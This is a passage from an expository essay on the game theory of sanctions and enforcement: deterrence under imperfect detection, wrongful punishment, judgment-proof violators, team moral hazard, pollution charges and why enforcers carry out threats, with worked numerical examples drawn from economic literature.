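Firm 1 also has to predict firm 2's price, but Varian suggests that firms could find the equilibrium by playing repeatedly. In each round, firm 1 sets its price equal to the previous tax, and firm 2 moves the tax in whichever direction would have raised its profit. If both prices start at 2 and firm 2 adjusts the tax by half the difference between its compensation and its marginal harm, the tax moves to 5, 6.5, 5.75 and 4.6 before settling at 5.

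Collusion is a more serious problem. If firm 1 names 6 and firm 2 names 5, the regulator pays out 30 and collects 25 plus a fine of 1, so the firms gain 4 at its expense. The squared fine does little to deter this because it is tiny when the difference is small. Varian recommends a fine proportional to the difference. At 10 per unit, the firms would gain 5 from the same reports but pay a fine of 10.

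Players in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate without the regulator's taxes if each first offers to pay the other for cooperating. In Varian's example, one player would gain 2 by abandoning joint cooperation and the other would gain 1. In equilibrium, the second player offers the first 2, the first offers the second 1, and both cooperate. Someone still has to enforce these offers. In the running example, offers of 2 each would make joint compliance an equilibrium, but joint violation would also remain one, as it does under a sanction of 2 or slightly more.

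### When the best policy allows for some defiance

A state that threatens another with sanctions usually knows what it wants, but often does not know how much the other state would endure to avoid complying. In *Sanctions as revelation regimes*, Verdier (2008) models a sanctioner that offers a target a reward for complying and threatens a sanction for defying. The target is either soft, meaning it loses little by complying, or tough. The target knows which it is, but the sanctioner knows only the odds. The target can also go to war. The sanctioner wants to avoid this, so it cannot threaten anything worse for the target than war.

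In a simplified example, compliance raises the sanctioner's payoff by 7. It lowers the target's payoff by 2 if the target is soft and by 8 if the target is tough, and there is a 60% chance that the target is soft. War would lower the target's payoff by 3, so no threat can exceed 3. Imposing a sanction lowers the sanctioner's payoff by half as much as the target's.

The sanctioner could make sure that even a tough target complies. A tough target loses 8 by complying, so the sanctioner must add a reward of 5 to the threat of 3, which leaves the sanctioner with 7 − 5 = 2. Verdier calls this "blind compliance", because the sanctioner never learns which type it faced. Alternatively, the sanctioner could offer no reward and threaten a sanction of 2 or slightly more. A soft target complies, but a tough one defies, and the sanctioner loses 1 by imposing the sanction. The sanctioner's average payoff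 is 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 1 = 3.8, which is better than 2, even though the target defies 40% of the time. Verdier calls this a "revelation regime", because the target's response reveals its type.

So sanctions can be well chosen even when the rate of compliance is low. Verdier cites a study of 116 episodes of economic sanctions that counted 34% as successes. Some of the failures may have been an expected result of the best available policy, but we can't tell how many from the success rate alone.

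The best policy depends on how heavy a sanction the sanctioner can threaten. If war would cost the target 6, a reward of 2 would be enough to win over a tough target, and securing compliance without knowing the target's type would yield 5. The best policy changes when war costs the target 4.8. At 8 or more, a threat alone makes both types comply, so the sanctioner doesn't need to know which it faces. If compliance were worth only 0.5 to the sanctioner, the threat of 2 would lose 0.1 on average, and the sanctioner would do better with what Verdier calls a "sham offer", which neither type will accept.

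In the earlier comparison, sanctions that work cost nothing, but in a revelation regime the sanctioner expects to impose some of them. The threat of 2 costs it 0.4 on average, because 40% of targets are tough. A reward of 2 would also win over soft targets, at an average cost of 1.2. The reward would cost less than the threat if imposing a sanction cost the sanctioner more than 1.5 times what it cost the target. In the full model, sanctions can also force partial compliance from a defiant target by depriving it of resources, which makes revelation more attractive.

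Verdier illustrates each policy with a historical case. The example of a revelation regime is from 1989, when the United States offered Iraq trade and aid if it moderated its behaviour and threatened continued or tougher sanctions if it did not. The example of blind compliance is from 1976, when South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for a bomb. The United States threatened to withhold nuclear fuel and equipment and promised to keep its troops in South Korea. The example of a sham offer is the League of Nations' response to Italy's invasion of Abyssinia in 1935, an embargo that covered arms but not the oil on which the invasion depended.

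The cases are weak evidence for the model because Verdier chose them for their fit and judged quantities such as the target's toughness informally. Even so, the fit is imperfect. The United States could easily have cut off South Korea's nuclear fuel, a condition that favours revelation over blind compliance in the model. A sham offer in the model contains no sanctions, but Italy faced real ones, so Verdier has to widen "sham offer" to cover any offer designed not to produce compliance.

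## What if violations cannot be reliably observed?

Sanctioners usually miss most violations. Polinsky and Shavell's survey *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005) cites American figures from the 1990s in which police made an arrest for 13.8% of burglaries and the tax authority audited 1.7% of individual returns. People considering a violation can discount the threatened sanction by their chance of escaping it.

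Let p be the probability that the sanctioner detects and punishes a violation. A risk-neutral player cares only about average results, so what matters to them is the expected sanction, p × S. They comply if

pS ≥ deviation gain.

The designer therefore divides each of the earlier thresholds by p. In the running example, if the sanctioner catches half of all violations, the Nash threshold rises from 2 to 4 and the dominance threshold from 4 to 8. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the same kind of condition for their simulated AI firms. A US taxpayer who hid a dollar of income tax in 1995 would have paid back the dollar plus a 20% penalty if audited, so the expected cost was about 2 cents. For fines alone to make evasion unprofitable, the bill after an audit would have had to be about $59 for every dollar of tax hidden.

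Becker saw that this could save money. If only the product pS matters, a government can halve the probability, double the sanction and get the same behaviour with fewer police and courts. In the extreme case, it would catch almost nobody and ruin the few it caught. Becker thought the savings might help to explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh punishments with low rates of conviction. But modern governments rarely go nearly this far, for several good reasons.

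### Punishing people who complied

Suppose that the sanctioner also punishes compliers by mistake, with probability q. Complying then has an expected cost of qS, so violating brings no gain if

(p − q)S ≥ deviation gain.

With a gain of 2, p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the sanction must be at least 5, compared with 4 if there were no wrongful punishment. Each complier also expects to lose 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so joint compliance is worth 2.5 to each player instead of 3.

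Polinsky and Shavell derive an equivalent condition and point out that letting violators off and punishing compliers both weaken deterrence. Punishing compliers does so because a crew that risks a fine either way has less reason to stay within its quota. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, had already remarked that convicting innocent people encourages crime for this reason. If q equals p, no sanction can deter anyone, and if q is higher than p, raising the sanction makes violating more attractive.

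When the sanction is just large enough, a complier's expected loss is

qS = gain × q/(p − q) = gain/(p/q − 1).

The loss depends only on the ratio of p to q. If the sanctioner checks a tenth as often, so that p = 0.05 and q = 0.01, the sanction has to rise to 50, but a complier still loses 0.5 on average. Losses vary more, however, because a complier now faces a 1% chance of losing 50 instead of a 10% chance of losing 5.

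To reduce the average loss, the sanctioner has to get better at telling violators from compliers, or demand stronger evidence before punishing anyone. Stronger evidence usually lowers both probabilities, but it may lower q by more:

| Standard of proof | p | q | Sanction needed | Complier's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Strong | 0.3 | 0.02 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

These mistakes reduce the advantage sanctions had over rewards in the earlier comparison, where sanctions that worked cost nothing. If the scheme works, both players comply, so everyone the sanctioner punishes is innocent. Under the weak standard, two players who met every day for a year would pay about 365 in mistaken fines.

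Mistaken fines can also drive away the players the designer most wants to keep. A player who could earn 2.7 elsewhere would stay for a payoff of 3 but not for 2.5. Polinsky and Shavell mention a remedy proposed by the economist Ivan Png, which is to subsidise participation. In the running example, the designer could pay every player 0.5 whether or not they comply. This leaves the difference in payoff between complying and violating unchanged, and if everyone complies, the mistaken fines cover the payments on average. A player's payment must not depend on that player's own fine, or it would refund part of the sanction.

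Inaccurate measurement may also lead people to comply too much. Suppose a crew earns 1 per tonne of fish, its boat holds 12 tonnes and its quota is 10. The harbour's scales are out by up to a tonne in either direction, with every error equally likely, and the crew pays a fine of 5 if the scales show more than 10. Each tonne landed between 9 and 11 then adds 2.5 to the expected fine and only 1 to earnings, so the crew stops at 9. A much lower fine would lead it to fill the boat, and no flat fine would get it to land exactly 10. But an authority that knew how inaccurate the scales were could announce a quota of 11, and the crew would then land 10.

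### Players with little to lose

The most basic limit on a sanction is what the violator owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) observes that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. "Judgment proof" is the legal term for people who cannot pay a court judgment against them. The problem also affects large companies. In one of Shavell's examples, an electricity company with $100 million in assets considers building a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage. It may build the plant, or spend too little on safety, because it can lose only the $100 million.

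If a player has at most W to lose, the sanction cannot exceed W, and the condition becomes a minimum for the quality of detection:

p − q ≥ gain/W.

If a player gains 2 from a violation, has at most 8 to lose and is never wrongly punished, p must be at least 0.25. To make compliance dominant in the running example, where the largest gain is 4, p must be at least 0.5. The limit on what a player can lose also affects the choice between standards of proof. The strong standard requires a sanction of 7.1, which a player with 8 to lose can bear but a player with 6 cannot. The sanctioner would then have to monitor more closely or accept weaker evidence, and weaker evidence means more mistaken punishment of the people who have the least.

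The choice between strict liability and negligence also matters. Suppose an accident would do damage of 200, and a precaution that takes effort worth 10 cuts the probability of an accident from 20% to 10%. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents damage of 20 on average. Under strict liability, injurers pay for every accident, so the precaution saves an injurer with assets of A only 0.1 × A, and the injurer takes it only if A is at least 100. Under a negligence rule, injurers who took the precaution pay nothing. The precaution then removes a 20% chance of losing everything, so an injurer takes it if A is at least 50. Shavell proves this advantage of negligence in a more general model in which injurers choose how much care to take. Negligence works on some injurers for whom strict liability is too weak, but neither rule works on injurers with very few assets.

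Another option is to punish the dangerous act instead of the harm. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, a firm keeps chemicals in a substandard tank that has a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. A fine of $10 million after a rupture and a fine of $1 million for using the tank have the same expected value, but far more firms could pay the smaller one. This requires inspectors who can recognise a substandard tank.

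Insurance could extend what a player has to lose. But Shavell notes that somebody with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would not otherwise have to bear, so people with few assets often won't buy it voluntarily. A designer might make cover a condition of taking part, but this would work well only if insurers could observe how careful their customers were and adjust premiums to match. Otherwise, people with full cover would have little reason to be careful.

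Societies also use imprisonment, which can punish people who have no money. Polinsky and Shavell think this is largely why prison is the usual sanction for theft and violence, where harm is high, detection is unlikely and offenders tend to be poor. In their basic model, a government should use the largest possible fine before adding any prison time, because a fine only transfers money, while imprisonment harms the prisoner and costs the state money.

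### Side effects of heavy sanctions

Even a player who could pay an enormous fine may respond to it in ways the designer doesn't want. Stigler doubted Becker's reason for moderate punishments, that offenders' gains count as a benefit to society, and offered a different one. A thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000. Punishments for lesser offences have to leave room for heavier ones, so that people who offend anyway have a reason not to do something worse, which economists call marginal deterrence.

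For example, suppose that a crew would gain 3 by exceeding its quota and 4 by fishing with dynamite, which also destroys the reef. The authority detects either violation with a probability of 0.25 and can impose a fine of at most 8. If it sets both fines at 8, the expected fine is 2 for either violation, and the crew uses dynamite because that leaves it with 2 rather than 1. If the authority lowers the fine for exceeding the quota to 3, the crew would get 2.25 from exceeding the quota and 2 from dynamite, so it exceeds the quota instead. But the lower fine no longer deters another crew that would gain only 1.5 by exceeding its quota. Polinsky and Shavell describe this conflict between deterring minor offences and deterring more serious ones.

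There is some evidence that legislators and courts take account of marginal deterrence. In *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, Crino, Immordino and Piccolo combined data on individual sentences in the United States with differences between states over 50 years, and found longer sentences where the maximum penalty was higher or monitoring was cheaper, as the theory predicts. This is a correlation, and it concerns how states punish, so it doesn't establish that offenders respond like the thief in the example.

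Lighter sanctions can also deter minor offences when one patrol looks for all kinds of violation at once. If the maximum fine is 8, the authority needs a detection probability of p = 0.25 to deter a violation that gains the offender 2. At that probability, a fine of 2 deters a violation that gains 0.5. Becker's argument for very high fines and very little policing applies best to offences that an authority can police separately.

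Heavier sanctions also give violators more reason to hide. Suppose a crew gains 5 from a violation, more than the authority can deter, and can cut the probability of detection from 0.5 to 0.2 by spending 0.5 on concealment. With a fine of 1, concealment would reduce the expected fine by only 0.3, so the crew doesn't hide its catch. With a fine of 4, concealment reduces it by 1.2, so the crew does. Quadrupling the fine therefore raises the expected fine only from 0.5 to 0.8. For a crew that gains 2, the possibility of concealment raises the fine needed for deterrence from 4 to 7.5. Becker similarly mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. In both cases p falls as S rises, so the designer cannot choose the two independently.

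A risk-averse person would rather lose 1 for certain than take a 10% chance of losing 10. Raising the sanction by a tenth therefore affects such people more than raising the probability by a tenth, which seems to strengthen the case for rare, heavy fines. But these fines also expose everyone who might have to pay one to a risk they dislike. When people can be punished wrongly, this includes those who comply, who usually far outnumber the violators. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best fine for risk-averse people is generally below the maximum, and that mistakes can be a reason to lower it substantially.

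Prison sentences may work the other way round. Even a short sentence carries the stigma, and people tend to give less weight to more distant years. Suppose somebody gives each successive year in prison 20% less weight than the one before. Ten years then feel like about 4.5, so a 10% chance of a ten-year sentence deters this person less than half as much as one certain year, even though the expected time in prison is the same.

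### Certainty against severity

If only the product pS mattered, a given percentage rise in p or S would have the same effect. Criminologists since Cesare Beccaria have thought that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, and the evidence on crime mostly supports them. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) reviewed about twenty years of economic research and found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to the availability of legal work, but far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. In an earlier study of American cities from 1960 to 2010, they estimated that 10% more police reduces crime by about 5%, with each crime weighted by its cost to society. Part of that reduction comes from police taking offenders off the streets rather than from deterrence.

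For severity, the best evidence comes from sudden changes in the punishment that particular people face. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a 2017 update of an influential review from 2013, picks out five studies as convincing:

| What the study examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Threat of jail for not paying court fines, in a randomised trial | Substantial rise in payment |
| California's "three strikes" law, with at least 25 years in prison for a third serious offence | About 20% fewer arrests among people with two strikes |
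| Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia | No apparent effect |
| Move to adult courts at 18 in Florida | Very small fall in offending, indistinguishable from zero |
| Move to adult courts, in a national survey of young men | No convincing effect on self-reported crime |

Young men in the national survey did notice the change. On average, their estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points when they came of age. The Californian result is the clearest sign that long sentences can deter, but the researchers behind it calculated that the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit of preventing those crimes. A separate review for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, whose author also reproduced many of the original analyses, similarly concluded that the prospect of prison does not deter much crime at current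 levels.

Nagin refines the traditional claim, arguing that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the certainty or severity of what the courts do afterwards. One explanation is that an arrest brings losses that no judge imposes, such as the disapproval of family and the loss of a job. In the model, if a violator who is caught loses 15 in this way on top of a sanction of 5, the expected loss is p × 20. Raising p by a tenth raises the expected loss by a tenth, while raising the sanction by a tenth raises it by only a fortieth. Becker had inferred from the greater effect of certainty that offenders must like risk, but they need not if being caught is harmful in itself.

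Certainty may therefore have less of an advantage over severity where being caught carries no stigma and the sanction is an immediate fine. Most of the studies also examine increases in sentences that were already long, and Nagin infers that severity has diminishing returns, not that it never matters. Going from no sanction to a moderate one could have a large effect even if going from ten years to fifteen has almost none. In the trial with court fines, a short jail term was enough because it was imminent and nearly certain.

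*Encouraging Desistance from Crime* (Doleac, 2023) reviews research on people who have already been punished, and still refers readers to the 2013 and 2017 reviews for deterrence in general. It reports that half of those released from American prisons return within three years. This suggests that experiencing a severe sanction often isn't enough to prevent further violations, though it isn't a direct measure of deterrence, since the threat had already failed to stop these people. *Criminal Deterrence* (Raskolnikov, 2020) criticises the whole literature for concentrating on street crime. Companies deciding whether to pollute or fix prices might respond to penalties quite differently from young men deciding whether to steal a car.

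### When only the group's result is visible

Sometimes the sanctioner can tell that somebody has committed a violation but not who. A manager can see what a team produces without knowing how hard each member worked, and an inspector can measure the pollution in a river without knowing which farm it came from. The obvious response is to base everyone's pay or penalty on the total output or pollution.

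Holmstrom (1982) identified the difficulty in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Suppose each of two or more workers chooses an effort that nobody else can observe, and total output, which everyone can observe, rises smoothly with effort. Holmstrom proved that if the workers always divide the whole output among themselves, no sharing rule makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium, provided that efficiency requires each worker to make some effort but less than their maximum.

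For example, let two workers choose efforts e₁ and e₂. Output is e₁ + e₂, and effort e costs a worker e²/2. The marginal unit of effort adds 1 to output and costs e, so the efficient effort is 1 for each worker. Output is then 2, each worker's effort costs 0.5, and the surplus is 1. If the workers share output equally, each receives only half of what their extra effort produces, so each chooses effort 1/2. Output falls to 1 and the surplus to 0.75.

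Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, describe a "fake proof" that no rule for sharing output can lead every worker to choose the efficient effort. The proof uses calculus to argue that each worker would have to receive the whole of any small increase in output, which is impossible because their shares can't add up to more than the increase. Border calls it fake because it covers only sharing rules under which pay changes smoothly, and a rule could also contain a sudden drop in pay.

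The example shows why a sudden drop doesn't help as long as the workers keep everything. Suppose one of them cuts their effort from 1 to 0.9. Output falls from 2 to 1.9, and the worker saves effort worth (1 − 0.81)/2 = 0.095. To discourage this, the rule must cut that worker's pay by at least 0.095 when output is 1.9. It must do the same to the other worker, because either could have caused the fall and nobody can tell which of them did. Total pay must therefore fall by at least 0.19. But output has fallen by only 0.1, so the workers would have to give at least 0.09 to somebody else or throw it away.

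Once the team can give up output, a simple contract works. Each worker gets 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. If the other worker chooses an effort of 1, a worker who matches it gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while a worker who does less gets no pay, so efficient effort is an equilibrium. Zero effort is also an equilibrium, because a worker whose colleague does nothing would have to supply 2 units alone, at a cost of 2, to earn 1. There are also unequal equilibria, such as efforts of 0.8 and 1.2, in which one worker makes up for the other.

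A gentler rule removes these extra equilibria. The study notes *Holmstrom (1999)* describe one in which each worker bears the full shortfall. In their example, a worker gets 1 − (2 − output) when output is below 2, and half the output otherwise. Below the target, each extra unit of effort now raises a worker's own pay by one unit, and the only equilibrium is for both workers to supply an effort of 1. But if neither worker did anything, each would owe 1, so the rule requires workers who can pay.

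### Who keeps the withheld output?

Holmstrom saw this as a new reason for firms to have owners. An owner who doesn't work in the team can keep the output the workers forfeit, which gives such firms an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among their workers.

The alternative is for the workers to promise to destroy the output, but that promise is hard to believe. If output comes to 1.9, both would rather share it than destroy it. The notes in *Holmstrom (1999)* point out that the arrangement is not renegotiation-proof. Workers who expect to abandon the contract and share equally will go back to efforts of 1/2. Assigning the forfeited output to an outsider solves this problem, because the outsider has no reason to give it back.

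But the outsider then gains when the team fails, as Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal pointed out in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (1984). Under the all-or-nothing contract, the outsider gets nothing if output is 2 and 1.99 if it is 1.99. The outsider could secretly pay one worker 1.1 to fall slightly short. That worker gains about 0.1, the outsider keeps 0.89, and the other worker is paid nothing. Under the gentler rule, the most the outsider and one worker can jointly gain from such a deal falls from about 1 to 0.5.

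If the workers are risk-averse, the team may be able to do without an outsider. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) analyses a "massacre" contract, which punishes all the members but one if output is low. A lottery can pick the survivor, who also collects what the others lose, so all the output stays in the team. Risk-neutral workers would care only about their average pay, which still adds up to the whole output, so the theorem would apply to them. Risk-averse workers also dislike the risk itself, so the lottery can deter them from shirking. Rasmusen found that this contract achieves efficient effort in a wider range of cases than any other contract that keeps all the output in the team.

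Collective punishment causes much larger expected losses when bad luck can trigger it, especially in large groups. Suppose that 100 farms drain into a river, and even if they all comply, there is a 10% chance that heavy rain will push pollution above the limit. If one farm's violation raises this chance to 11%, then p − q is only 0.01. To offset a gain of 2 from violating, the penalty must be 200 for every farm, so each farm expects to lose 20 even when they all comply.

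### A charge on pollution that nobody can trace

Kathleen Segerson proposed a charge based on total pollution in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1988). "Nonpoint" pollution is the kind that reaches the water from many scattered places, so that regulators cannot trace it to a particular source. Suppose two farms each earn 4x − x²/2 by releasing x units of pollution, and each unit does harm of 3. Left alone, each farm releases 4 units. The social optimum is 1 unit each, where a further unit would be worth exactly 3 to the farm. The regulator measures only the total, and charges each farm

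3 × (total pollution − 2).

Each farm now pays for all the harm that an extra unit does, whatever the other farm releases, so releasing 1 unit is dominant. If both do so, neither pays anything. Rain that raises the reading raises both bills, but it doesn't change how much more a farm pays for releasing another unit. The charge therefore still works when measurements are noisy, as long as the errors don't depend on what the farms do. If the errors average zero, the bills of farms that comply do too.

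When pollution falls below the target, the formula becomes a subsidy, so the farms can gain by colluding. If both released nothing, each would receive 6, compared with the 3.5 it earns by complying. Together they would gain 5, and the regulator would pay out 12. Society would lose 1, because the farms would give up 7 in production to avoid harm of 6. The regulator can prevent this by charging for pollution above the target and paying nothing for pollution below it. Releasing 1 unit each remains the only equilibrium, but it is no longer a dominant strategy, since a farm whose neighbour released nothing could release 2 units without charge.

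A flat fine on both farms whenever the total exceeds 2 has the same weakness as the all-or-nothing contract. A farm gains 4.5 by going from 1 unit to 4, so a fine of 5 makes joint compliance an equilibrium. But if one farm releases 4 units, the other will pay the fine however little it releases, so it may as well release 4 too.

Laboratory experiments have tested these schemes with volunteers who played the polluters for money. In John Spraggon's *Exogenous targeting instruments as a solution to group moral hazards* (2002), Segerson's charge brought total pollution close to the target, with or without the subsidy, and a flat group fine was less dependable. Even when the total was right, individuals often strayed from their own best choices, some polluting too much and others cutting back too far. In *Efficiency of Nonpoint Source Pollution Instruments* (2005), by François Cochard, Marc Willinger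 and Anastasios Xepapadeas, the polluters themselves suffered from the pollution. The charge without a subsidy again did well and the group fine did fairly well, but the charge with a subsidy left the group worse off than no regulation.

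## Why would the sanctioner carry out the sanction?

Every calculation so far has assumed that a crew that violates automatically loses S from its payoff. In practice, somebody has to choose to impose the fine, which may take money, effort or nerve. If the crew expects the sanctioner to back down, the size of the fine makes no difference.

### A threat nobody would carry out

Suppose a harbour authority monitors one crew, which gets 3 by complying and 5 by violating. The authority can fine the crew 5, but only by going to court, which costs the authority 1. The fine goes to the national treasury. The crew moves first, and the authority sees whether the crew complied.

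- The crew complies: crew 3, authority 4.
- The crew violates, and the authority then chooses:
  - to impose the fine: crew 0, authority 0;
  - to let it pass: crew 5, authority 1.

In one Nash equilibrium, the crew complies because the authority plans to fine violators. Violating would reduce the crew's payoff from 3 to 0, and the authority loses nothing by planning a fine it never has to impose. But the plan is not believable. Once the crew has violated, the authority gets 1 if it does nothing and 0 if it goes to court, so a crew that works this out will violate.

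Subgame perfection, which Varian's compensation mechanism also relied on, excludes equilibria of this kind. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onwards. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' plans form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those they never expect to reach. The usual way to find one is to start with the last choice and work backwards. In this game, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is the one in which the crew violates and the authority does nothing. Raising the fine to 500 would not help, because it would not change the authority's payoffs.

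So besides meeting the condition for the crew, the designer has to make punishing a violation at least as good for the sanctioner as not punishing it. Letting the authority keep part of the fine can do this. If it kept 2, it would get 2 by going to court and 1 by letting the violation pass. But it could then also gain 1 by fining a crew that had complied. Unless somebody else checks the authority's work, any share that covers its cost of fining a violator also covers its cost of fining a crew that complied.

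### Who guards the guardians?

Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), is about what makes enforcers do their job. The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought guarding wives was useless because the guards could not be trusted either. Plato had been more hopeful. In *The Republic*, Glaucon calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

Hurwicz rejects the argument, which economists sometimes make, that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself because nobody gains by departing from it. The argument covers only the moves that the rules allow. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, even if no bidder can gain by changing their bid, one might gain by bribing the auctioneer. Hurwicz calls the permitted moves legal strategies and the others illegal ones. The "true game" contains both, with their real consequences, and enforcement succeeds if the illegal strategies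 in it are less attractive than the legal ones. Hurwicz considers requiring that a legal strategy dominate every illegal one, but settles for a weaker condition, because even a normally law-abiding person may do badly by obeying the law when everyone else breaks it. The choice is the same as that between the dominance condition and the Nash condition.

Enforcers are also players in the true game, and an inspector who takes bribes is using an illegal strategy. If every guardian needs another guardian, enforcement requires "an infinity of guardians", which Hurwicz notes "is not usually available".

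Hurwicz argues that real chains of guardians can end in several ways. Some punishments need no guardian, such as a device that slashes the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. Some people, whom Hurwicz calls "intervenors", have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power or respect to keep lower officials honest. Voters can also serve as the top guardians. If elected officials supervise a corrupt police force, voters can vote them out, which gives the officials a reason to control the police. The police in turn guard the voters, so the chain forms a loop.

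Ambition can also motivate people who are not unusually virtuous to carry out sanctions. In one of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting operation that led to arrests and prosecutions. The operation advanced these officials' careers and protected them from blame for the corruption.

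Hurwicz calls this "casual empiricism", and it supports only the modest conclusion that Juvenal was wrong if he meant that enforcement is always impossible. A given rule may still be unenforceable in a given society, and Hurwicz cites Prohibition in the United States as an example.

Hurwicz also describes a circle of three guards, in which the first protects a treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third. He says this works if being watched makes the guards behave honestly, which is a large assumption. Each guard has a reason to do their duty if they expect the other two to do so, but may as well look away if they expect the others to look away. The circle can therefore have a good equilibrium, in which all three do their duty, and a bad one, in which none do.

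### A law as words on paper

If honest and corrupt enforcement can both be equilibria, what does passing a law change? The economist Kaushik Basu (2018) argues in *The Republic of Beliefs* that a law cannot change anyone's payoffs by itself, because it is only ink on paper. In his example, you drive on a German autobahn at 120 kilometres an hour in 1970, when there is no speed limit, and slow down in 1973, when the government introduces a limit of 100. The standard explanation is that the law changed your payoffs by adding an expected fine. But the road, the car and the police are the same as the day before, and the police could have stopped you then too. The standard explanation works only if officials are "robots who will automatically do what the law asks them to do", a phrase of Basu's that Odorović (2020) quotes in a review of the book.

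In *Laws and Authority* (2016, first drafted in 1998), Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite put the argument in its most general form. They imagine a "Game of Life" that includes everyone, officials among them, and everything anyone could do. Physics determines the outcomes. For example, if enough strong people try to lock somebody up, they will succeed.

1. Passing a law does not change what anyone is able to do, or what physically happens as a result.
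2. It does not change how much anyone likes or dislikes those results.
3. It does not change what anyone knows about the circumstances.
4. Nash equilibria depend on nothing else, so the full game has the same equilibria before and after the law.

On this view, a law can only move people from one existing equilibrium to another. It does this by making the new equilibrium a focal point, an outcome that people settle on because they expect others to. A law prescribing an outcome that isn't an equilibrium will fail, because some citizen or official will do better by ignoring it.

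Basu illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma that has a third player, an officer who chooses whether to enforce the law. Each cell gives the payoffs of player 1, player 2 and the officer.

| | Officer does not enforce | Officer enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
| Only player 1 violates | 8, 1, 2 | 6, 1, 1 |
| Only player 2 violates | 1, 8, 2 | 1, 6, 1 |
| Both violate | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

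The game has two equilibria in pure strategies. In one, both players violate and the officer does not enforce. In the other, both comply and the officer enforces. The law may lead all three to expect the second equilibrium, even though it changes none of the payoffs.

A weakness of the example is that its good equilibrium depends on everyone choosing at once. If the officer can see what the others do before choosing, then after a lone violation the officer gets 2 by doing nothing and 1 by enforcing, so the officer does nothing. The violator gets 8 instead of 7, and the threat fails as the harbour authority's did. Including the officer as a player in the table doesn't explain why an officer would ever punish anyone.

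Odorović makes a similar point. If officers enforce the law because their superiors would otherwise punish them, their payoffs should include that punishment. It is hard to see why a superior would punish an officer for failing to enforce a speed limit that did not exist, so Odorović concludes that the law must change payoffs after all.

I think the best reply is to separate two games.

In the small game between a driver and an officer, passing the law changes the payoffs because captains and judges start to behave differently. In the full game, a captain could always have adopted the plan of punishing officers who ignore whatever parliament has passed, so the law makes nothing new possible. Mailath and colleagues imagine a law that sets a tax of 12.27% of income. If tax officials, judges and jailers all acted as though this law existed, paying 12.27% would be an equilibrium even without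 it. Passing the law still matters because nobody would hit on that figure unless someone announced it.

They also give historical cases in which behaviour differed from written law. Connecticut had a law against contraceptives for many years, but shops sold them openly and officials didn't intervene. Courts in California went on applying Mexican law long after the United States had taken the territory. These cases are good evidence against assuming that enforcement is automatic, though they don't prove that laws leave the full game unchanged.

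### Testing the premises

The first premise is true almost by definition, because the Game of Life includes every move that anybody could make. Hiring police and building prisons are therefore moves within the game rather than changes to it. A game this general is far too large to analyse, as Mailath and colleagues admit.

The second premise is the most doubtful. Some people feel guilty about breaking a law because it is a law. Mailath and colleagues accept this but set it aside. Odorović reports that Basu also accepts, late in the book, that a new law can give people "pangs of conscience". Such feelings can create new equilibria. In the running example, if guilt lowered each player's payoff from breaking the law by more than 2, joint compliance would be an equilibrium without any officer.

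Laws can also convey information, contrary to the third premise. In an example from Mailath and colleagues, ordinary drivers gain 1 by speeding and expect to lose 2x in penalties, where x is the share of drivers who keep to the limit. The expected penalty rises with x because a speeder is easier to catch when few others speed. Ordinary drivers therefore keep to the limit if they expect more than half of the others to do so. Reckless drivers gain 3 by speeding, so they always speed. There is a 25% chance that they make up one third of all drivers and a 75% chance that they make up two thirds.

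Prudent drivers know only their own type. They take being prudent as a sign that prudent drivers are common, so they raise their estimate of the chance of the good case to 40%. Even if all prudent drivers kept to the limit, each would expect x to be only 7/15, just under half, so everyone speeds. A court that knows which case holds can change this by announcing a limit only in the good case. Prudent drivers then know that two thirds of drivers will obey, and they obey too. If road safety matters enough, the court may be tempted to announce a limit in the bad case as well. But if it always did so, drivers would learn nothing from the announcement, and everyone would speed again.

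Another objection is that the theory predicts too little, even if its premises hold. *The Inevitability and Indeterminacy of Game-Theoretic Accounts of Legal Order* (2017) argues that game theory can show how obeying the law may serve the interests of citizens and officials, but not which equilibrium a society will reach. So even if a good equilibrium exists, a designer's announcement may not bring it about. Clear wording probably helps, because Hadfield and Weingast (2010), in *What is Law?*, find that law can coordinate enforcement only to the extent that it classifies conduct unambiguously as wrongful or not.

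### Punishing whoever fails to punish

Repetition can give the sanctioner a reason to act. Suppose the harbour authority faces the crew every season, and a single unpunished violation would lead the crew to violate in every later season. Going to court lowers the authority's payoff by 1 now but keeps it at 4 instead of 1 in every later season. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 next season. Going to court is worthwhile if 3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.25.

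This relies on the authority caring about future violations. A salaried inspector may not care, but a version of Hurwicz's circle can still work. Suppose there are three inspectors, imposing a fine costs an inspector 1, and whoever pays the fine loses 5. The rules are:

- If the crew violates, inspector 1 fines it the next season.
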